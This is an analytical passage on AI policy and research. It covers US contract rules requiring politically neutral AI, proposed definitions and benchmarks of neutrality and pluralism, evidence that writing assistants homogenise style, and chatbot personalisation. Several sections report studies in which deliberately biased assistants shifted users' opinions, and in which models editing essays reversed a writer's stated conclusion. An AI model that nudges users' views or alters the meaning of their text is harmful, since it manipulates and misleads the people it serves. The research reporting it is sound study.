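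The four compulsory items would reveal little about a hidden slant. An acceptable use policy restricts users rather than the model, and a tutorial need not mention politics. System prompts and bias tests are much more informative, but vendors have to supply them only if the agency asks. Vendors also send the documents to the agency, so a citizen who uses a government chatbot may never see them. Vought suggests, however, that models used by the public may need more documentation.

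Under the guidance, agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### The rules in late 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent months revising a standard contract clause on AI. An early draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that the draft offered no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tested its model for bias between demographic groups, as state laws increasingly require, the government might treat the testing itself as ideological.

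*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major concerns in August, and that the principles were among the disputed points. The privacy group EPIC and three other organisations urged GSA to remove the principles, which they considered ill-defined (EPIC, 2026).

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors must supply documents about the principles on request, although the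 clause no longer lists them. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking will follow.

GSA's softer wording did not change the executive order, and other departments still apply the order's two principles directly. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells its contracting staff that agencies must include both principles in every new solicitation and order for a language model. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the principles, and that its purchasing chief called compliance mandatory. Vendors therefore face different wording depending on which part of the government is buying.

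### The case for the order and the case against it

The government mainly argues that public money should not buy AI with a hidden agenda. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. People of any political view can recognise the second case as unequal treatment, because changing one word in the request changes the response. A federal employee who uses such a model to draft a leaflet might unknowingly pass its slant on to the public.

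There is also evidence that a chatbot's slant can influence how people intend to vote. In early 2024, researchers had people discuss politics with several chatbots that were not told to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political leanings were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, so the result does not prove manipulation, but a government has reason to ask whether its own software has a similar effect.

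The main objection is that the state decides what counts as neutral. The order's description of DEI includes distorting facts, which few people would defend, but also concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether these concepts describe American life accurately is partly a factual question and partly a contested one, and Americans are divided over them. Overton pluralism would require a model to explain both positions, but a vendor afraid of losing its contract may prefer that its model not mention the concepts at all.

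GSA's clause raises a similar doubt. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could justify rejecting a vendor by labeling content ideological (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

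The order applies only to government purchases and states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. But the government buys so much that its terms could influence the whole industry, as Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) points out. A developer that does not want to maintain a separate federal model may give every user the version that satisfies officials. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality was "really just unworkable" and that AI companies would adjust their speech to current political demands. A later administration could use the same contracts to enforce a different idea of neutrality.

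Both sides have a point, but the disclosure rules are easier to defend than the neutrality rule. Requiring companies to publish system prompts and bias tests would expose progressive and conservative slants equally well, and officials would not have to decide which ideas are dogmas.

### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a definition of neutrality that does not depend on officials' opinions. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) first rejects some simpler definitions. A chatbot trained never to change anyone's political views would have to hide good evidence, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Requiring a chatbot to be truthful is not enough either, because a selection of true facts can still mislead.

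Stray's alternative is maximum equal approval. An answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. For each possible answer y, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be its approval on the two sides.

1. Discard y if some other answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
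2. From these, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Suppose a user asks about gun control. An answer with one paragraph for each side gets approval from 72% of people who want stricter laws and 70% of people who don't. A refusal to answer gets approval from 30% of each group. The refusal has the smaller approval gap, but step 1 has already removed it because the other answer has higher approval in both groups.

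The researchers tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including guns, abortion and immigration. They took 200 prompts, some neutral and some angry, from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The other three also came from GPT-5.4. One argued for one side, one argued for the other, and one gave each side a short paragraph. 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

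Every issue had at least one answer that both sides rated highly. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval most often, and its ratings from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. Participants approved of it less than an answer that took their own side, but by less than 10%. This is encouraging for developers, who might expect users to abandon a chatbot that won't agree with them. But participants rated single answers in a survey, so the study cannot show which chatbot people would keep using for months.

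On average, liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's. On a few issues, most of the defaults leaned conservative. These results give some support to the order's concern about a political lean, but they don't show that developers introduced one on purpose.

Maximum equal approval has a weakness when one side is hard to please. Suppose one answer gets 30% approval from both sides, and another gets 28% from one side and 90% from the other. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so both pass step 1, and step 2 picks the first answer. The rule gives up 60 points of approval on one side to gain 2 on the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size, but somebody would have to choose between them.

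Approval also doesn't show whether an answer is true, so the researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. The order has a separate principle for facts, but many real questions involve both facts and values.

### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no definition can deliver complete neutrality. Moderate views between left and right are still political views. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Like pluralism, the ideal of neutrality rests on values that some people reject, such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to establish.

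They also give technical reasons. Models learn from text and ratings produced by people with opinions, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a biased answer because its outputs are partly random.

They do not conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

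| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Frustrates users and may withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering directly | Can confuse, or imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers; may make weak views look credible |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
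| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Rules out useful personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's known biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Confusing, and some models may be unsafe |

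The order combines several of these approaches. Its exception for judgements that are readily accessible to the user is a form of transparency, while its demand for nonpartisan tools is closer to uniform neutrality. Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism.

A model can also be too even-handed. Fisher and colleagues asked several older models about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, questions they thought needed a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides 69% of the time. A government that rewards balance without saying where it applies may get more answers like these.

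The argument rules out any promise of a model with no political effect. It is weaker against Stray's proposal, which sets a standard that a survey can check and that Stray acknowledges comes from democratic theory. Fisher and colleagues themselves suggest publishing a "political nutrition label" for each model. The label would list the model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and their likely sources, such as the training data. Buyers could use it without agreeing on what counts as neutral.

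### How companies test for political bias

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their own tests of political bias, and Stray and colleagues report that companies have adjusted their models to these tests since the order. Vought's guidance mentions one possible test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and then for one opposing them. If the first essay is persuasive and the second is short and full of warnings, the model has treated the two requests unequally.

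Paired prompts work well for detecting double standards like those in the order's examples, but they are less useful for judging a single answer to an open question. A model that writes two equally poor essays would pass, and so would one that refuses both requests.

Stray and colleagues criticise the three companies' tests more broadly, saying the methods are opaque, consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and do not check the scores against people's judgements. The companies also do not rigorously define words such as "balance" and "bias". A vendor's good score is therefore weak evidence that users on both sides would find its answers fair. In Stray and colleagues' own survey, the default answers of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned liberal on average. An agency that asks for bias results should also ask for the prompts and scoring rules, which the guidance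 permits.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure Overton pluralism directly. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other matters of opinion.

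1. Each participant wrote her own view on three of the questions.
2. She read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented her view.
3. She voted on statements that other participants had written.
4. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. The model's score was the average share of viewpoints it covered.

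The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means covering every viewpoint on every question. Taking the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would have raised the score only to 0.69. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

This score gives rare and common views equal weight, while a weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. The average weighted score was 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. The researchers suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

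Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with results from an earlier study of whether people thought models' answers favoured one party. Models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance. Coverage and neutrality are still different, because a bland centrist answer may seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

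A model can raise its coverage by padding its answer, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or find defensible. If people hold six views and a model lists eight, of which four match, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and its validity is 4/8, or 0.5. Mundada, Surana and colleagues build their benchmark in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* from online discussions, another source of real views.

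### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to give several perspectives without being asked. They used a dataset of everyday moral situations, each with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. For each situation, the model being trained wrote its own list of perspectives and a summary. Software matched these perspectives one to one with those in the dataset, so that one vague sentence could not count as several views.

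The model earned up to 1.5 points for covering the listed perspectives, up to 0.3 for keeping the perspectives in its answer distinct from each other, and up to 0.2 for following the format. Without the points for distinctness, a model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. But when distinctness counted as much as coverage, the model covered fewer of the listed perspectives.

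Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, from 21 to 47 out of 100 on new situations from the same collection. GPT-5.4 scored 39 when explicitly told to give several perspectives. The trained model lost its lead on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, where the views came from survey participants rather than from the kind of list it had trained on. With another AI model as judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and the trained model scored 0.428. This was still well above the 0.337 that Qwen3-8B scored with explicit instructions but without the training.

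The reward has no term for validity, so it does not penalize a model for adding a distinct perspective that nobody holds. Developers who use this method should check separately for invented views.

### Four answers to a question about guns

One OvertonBench question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect a broad Second Amendment right to bear arms. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 0.33 (2/6) unweighted, and 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants.

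The table compares that answer with three others. The approval figures are invented, as is the assumption that 15% of people hold the main gun-rights view.

| Answer | Approval from those for stricter laws | Approval from those against | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws and the mixed position | 80% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| One paragraph for each side | 72% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
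| All six viewpoints | 66% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Maximum equal approval selects the answer with a paragraph for each side. Coverage selects the one with all six viewpoints, which here is less popular with both sides because it takes longer to read. A test that measured only the difference between the sides would select the refusal. Unweighted coverage also gives the first two answers the same score, although gun-rights supporters would find one of them much fairer. A distributionally pluralist model would argue for stricter laws in about 61 of every 100 replies.

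It is unknown whether approval and coverage conflict this sharply in practice, because Stray and colleagues did not test answers that set out more than two sides. If readers liked the six-viewpoint answer best, it would score highest on both measures. The choice also depends on the use. A policy analyst in a federal agency may need all six viewpoints, including those that few people hold, while someone who asks a public chatbot a quick question may be better served by two paragraphs. A contract that requires only neutrality does not specify which kind of answer the vendor's system should give.

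## Writing assistants and the sameness of what people write

AI systems also affect what people write themselves. Email programs, word processors and web browsers offer to finish users' sentences as they type, and people ask chatbots for ideas, drafts and corrections. This help may improve each user's text, but if millions of people take suggestions from the same few models, their writing as a whole may lose variety. Researchers call this homogenisation, and Mill would have counted it as a loss to society.

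### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared 60 Indians with 58 Americans, each of whom had lived in only one country. Participants wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose the first three topics to bring out visible parts of a culture, and the email to bring out its underlying values.

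Some participants, chosen at random, wrote with autocomplete from GPT-4o. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, the model suggested up to ten words in grey, which she could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. The researchers' instructions to the model did not mention culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once a writer's text showed an Indian context.

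| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |

Both groups saved about the same amount of time, and the gap between 35% and 30% could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because the Americans wrote faster per suggestion accepted. That measure divides a writer's speed by the number of suggestions she accepted, so it tends to fall for anyone who accepts more. Two people who both write 0.4 words a second would score 0.1 and 0.08 if one accepted four suggestions and the other five. Indians also edited accepted suggestions in slightly more of their texts, 63.5% against 59.4%,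 but that gap is within the margin of error. The evidence that Indians had to work harder for the same benefit is therefore weak.

### How the texts grew alike

To measure similarity, the researchers had an OpenAI model convert each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

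The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts from the same country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The 2,784 pairs of unaided texts came from only 53 people, so these results are less certain than the paper's statistical tests imply.

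Cosine similarity does not show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the Indian one is nearly twice as large.

They also trained software to guess a writer's country from the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided texts to 83.5% on assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The emails contain no festivals or dishes, so the change must involve subtler features of the writing. Better grammar does not seem to explain it, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

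Some of the changes are easy to see. An Indian who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who wrote with AI suggestions ended with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Another who wrote alone described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and lemon pickle, while one with suggestions wrote of "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples, and there is only weak evidence that the suggestions changed which foods or holidays people chose. Three Indians who wrote with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food and none who wrote alone did, but the share who chose Christmas hardly changed.

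### Better stories and borrowed opinions

An earlier experiment found that AI can improve individual texts while making them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write short stories. Some wrote alone, some could see one story idea from a language model, and some could see up to five. The 600 people who evaluated the stories rated those in the five-idea group about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and less creative writers gained most. But stories by people who had seen AI ideas resembled each other more than the unaided stories did.

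Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, checked whether text length might explain such results. Longer texts can get more similar embeddings regardless of content, and the assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. Doshi and Hauser's result held up with three other embedding models, but after an adjustment for length it was weaker and of borderline statistical significance.

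Evidence from several studies of websites before and after ChatGPT is more doubtful. On two large technical sites in the Stack Exchange network, answers seemed to grow more alike after November 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, they found the same increase in similarity, so the measure had mostly detected longer answers. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because all their groups wrote texts of similar length.

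A writing assistant can also shift opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

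*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a successor study with 2,582 people published in Science Advances in March 2026, found the same effect on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Autocomplete also shifted people's views more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because they had in effect written the view themselves. In both studies the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the results don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are.

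### Whether ideas or wording converge

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. Recent experiments suggest that the loss depends on which part of the work the AI does.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through a boring class, and added a short explanation. One group worked alone. Another received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The rest invented their own metaphor and received five suggested explanations of it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others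 on the same topic, so a lower number means more variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors lost variety when the AI supplied the ideas, but hardly any when it only helped writers explain their own. Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers, but this difference was not detectable when the AI supplied the ideas. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement, both AI groups were more uniform than the people who wrote alone; even the group that got help only with wording, whose ideas stayed varied, wrote in a more uniform style.

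Larger collections of text also show style converging. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025; final version August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. When language models rewrote people's texts, they kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) similarly found that code entered in contests on the data science site Kaggle has become more alike in its literal wording since 2019, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

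Editing can still change what a text means. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all went the same way. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal. One student had written that the advantages of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked only to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

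This is compatible with Sourati and colleagues' finding that content is preserved, because an essay can keep its topic and most of its points while its conclusion changes. Someone who checks an edited draft only for fluency could easily miss that change.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write much of the essay. They were as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without AI, but said it was less creative and much less in their own voice. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher in this group than among people who wrote without AI. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Participants who used the model only for information or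 advice wrote essays much like those written without AI.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they don't show whether the newest ones edit more faithfully.

### Repetition within and between models

People who use the same model will get similar suggestions if the model keeps repeating itself. Using different models will not help much if those models also give similar replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They examined more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 replies from each model to each request.

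In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models to the same request were almost as similar as those from a single model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success. Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

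Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a subject and some vocabulary. They looked at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original figures suggest.

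The critics also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies included a river. The models may be less varied than people, or they may have learned a favourite human metaphor, which goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Testing these explanations requires answers from people, which Jiang and colleagues had not collected.

Other studies do compare AI output with people's. Neuroscience News reports that on standard creativity tests, AI answers resembled each other significantly more than people's did. Dong and Yakura gave three models the age, education, first language and other details of each of their human writers, and asked the models to write metaphors as those people. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including those by people who had received AI ideas. The model with the most varied metaphors, Claude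 Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the variety of people writing alone.

### How preference training can narrow a model's range

Training on preference data can turn a slight majority taste into a near-monopoly. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they started from. In theory, the best solution to that problem gives each reply y a new probability:

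new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y) / λ)

Here r(y) is the reply's reward, and λ is a number that sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its starting point. Suppose the starting model compares time to a river in 40% of its replies and to other things in the other 60%. Raters prefer the river to any alternative 60% of the time and have no preference among the alternatives. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the river's reward is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If λ is 0.2, training multiplies the river's weight by exp(0.41 / 0.2), or about 7.6. The river's share of replies becomes 0.4 × 7.6 / (0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6), or about 84%. If λ were 0.1, it would be about 97%.

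Nobody in this example dislikes the other metaphors, and raters choose them 40% of the time. The chatbot nearly stops offering them because it is trained to score well on each reply separately, and being different from other replies doesn't raise a reply's score. If raters had liked all the metaphors equally, training would not have changed how often the chatbot used each one.

The reward model may also misjudge the less common replies. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each reply in a set and found that reward models matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed about replies of similar overall quality.

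There is some direct evidence that this training matters. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, wrote argumentative essays that were more alike than those of people without help. In the same experiment, GPT-3, which lacked that training, caused no significant loss of variety.

Preference training is probably not the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues do not know why models from different companies produce similar output, but suggest the models may share training data or have learned from text that other models wrote.

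### Asking for more variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the model's temperature, but this soon damages the text. At the highest setting Dong and Yakura tried, about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish. Jiang and colleagues tried a more selective method called min-p sampling, but 61% of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

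Rewording the request works somewhat better. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among replies that clearly expressed one idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. Of the 750 replies about time, 132 offered a choice of metaphors although the request was for only one. In all, the replies compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in replies that offered a choice. The models could therefore produce rarer metaphors but seldom did when giving a single answer. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found in their five-country study when one model wrote four replies together.

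Giving people more suggestions does not guarantee that their writing will be more varied. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could see up to five ideas, and those in Dong and Yakura's received five metaphors, yet in both experiments their work became more alike. One likely reason is that different people may get much the same list, even if each list is varied. If so, an assistant would have to vary its suggestions between users as well as within each list, which neither experiment tested.

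### Keeping the writer's own style and ideas

An assistant could also learn how a particular person writes. *PersonaMail* is an email tool built to do this, out of concern that a model will write a polite, generic message without the sender's humour or cultural references. Such a tool addresses the loss of style that Dong and Yakura found when the AI only helped with wording. It would not keep people's ideas varied, since many people could express the same suggestion in their own voices.

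What the assistant learns from also matters. Dong and Yakura's simulated writers show that describing a person's background to a model does not reproduce the variety of real people. An assistant that knows only that its user is Indian may suggest Diwali instead of Christmas to someone who celebrates neither. Samples of the user's own writing would be a better guide, though an assistant that follows them could also preserve habits the user wants to change.

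The best-supported remedy is to let people come up with the ideas before the AI joins in. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Stories made entirely by AI were rated more creative than those made entirely by people, but were less varied. The researchers then gave people one type of task in an otherwise all-AI chain. Stories became more varied when people did the planning, and stayed as creative even though AI did everything afterwards. Having people do the revising also made the stories more varied, but less creative. Having people write the draft or review it made much less difference.

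Working with an AI in one's own language can also help keep writing varied. Some non-native speakers in Dong and Yakura's study did this and had the result translated into English at the end. Their metaphors were the most varied of all, but they had chosen to work this way, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

Writers have little personal reason to adopt such methods. In the same study, people who received AI metaphors had their work rated as more apt and better explained, while non-native speakers who received only explanations showed no clear gain. A writer who wants a good mark will take the ideas, even though the loss of variety affects everyone.

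### Whether people choose to write alike

Some convergence may be harmless or welcome. Nobody loses much if programmers lay out their code the same way. People have always copied good writing, and many of the assisted texts in these experiments received better ratings. An Indian applicant to an American company may want her letter to sound American, and it would be patronising to tell her to sound more Indian.

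Sounding like other people can also protect a writer. Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting makes it harder to infer personal characteristics from a text, which may hinder a psychologist looking for signs of illness but help an applicant who fears prejudice. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts now carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages, and some of those authors were probably trying to remove the traces. The paper also found that having a model rewrite the abstracts weakens the traces further.

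Accepting a suggestion is weak evidence of preferring it. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted more suggestions towards the end of a task, perhaps because the suggestions fitted better by then, or because the writers were tired. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were satisfied with essays that they said were not in their own voice. Warnings did not stop biased suggestions from shifting people's attitudes, so a writer may not be able to discount an influence even when she knows about it.

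An experiment could test whether Indian writers prefer American style or just follow the default. Researchers could randomly assign them an assistant that starts with American suggestions, one that starts with Indian suggestions, or one that varies them from person to person. If the writers moved towards American style with all three, that would suggest they wanted it. If they followed whichever suggestions came first, the default would be the better explanation. The researchers could also show writers their own assisted and unaided texts a week later, without labels, and ask which one expresses what they meant. Readers in both countries could judge the quality, since American readers alone might prefer what is familiar.

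Even if every writer preferred her assisted text, writing as a whole could still lose variety, because nobody choosing a sentence can see what everyone else has chosen. Measuring that loss would require following the same people for months, with and without an assistant, and comparing the range of their ideas separately from the style and length of their texts.

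## Chatbots that adapt to their users, and whether they can explain how

A writing assistant that learns one person's style can help her sound like herself. General chatbots now also adapt to their users, changing the length of an answer, its examples and sometimes the facts it includes. People get help that suits them better, but the answer becomes harder to explain because it may depend on what the system has stored or inferred about the user.

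### Instructions, memories and inferences

Suppose a woman who works night shifts at a hospital asks ChatGPT where in Chicago she should rent a flat. She may have written custom instructions, such as one to keep answers short. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance on what the chatbot should know and how it should respond.

The chatbot may also have saved memories of her, some at her request and others without being asked. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes another kind of memory, "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats", which the system can update. Depending on her plan and region, ChatGPT may also draw on her files and Gmail account.

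Cues in the conversation can affect the answer even if the system stores nothing about the user. Her spelling may suggest how much schooling she has had, and a mention of volunteer work may suggest her race. These inferences exist only as patterns in the network's internal activity, where she cannot see them. Together with the instructions and memories, they make up the system's user model.

A common way to personalise a chatbot is to add text about the user to the instructions that come before her message. The underlying model stays the same for everyone, and the added text may or may not change its answer. A model might also infer that a user earns little and still give her the same salary advice as anybody else. Knowing what information a model has about a user therefore only partly explains its answer.

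### What better-fitting answers are worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much users gain when a system chooses replies to suit them. The study used 115,396 comparisons from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote between replies from two unnamed models. From these votes, the researchers estimated how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features, and how widely their tastes differ.

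Accuracy mattered most, but people disagreed a good deal about presentation. On average, a table raises a reply's value by 0.16 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a user with average tastes picks a reply with a table over an otherwise equal one 1 / (1 + exp(−0.16)) = 54% of the time. But this value has a standard deviation of 0.78 across users. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 42% of users would rather not have the table, and a chatbot that follows the average taste still includes it.

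The researchers then simulated 1,000 users and compared ways of serving them. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value of the ten models they considered. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the baseline.

| What the system knows | What it does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
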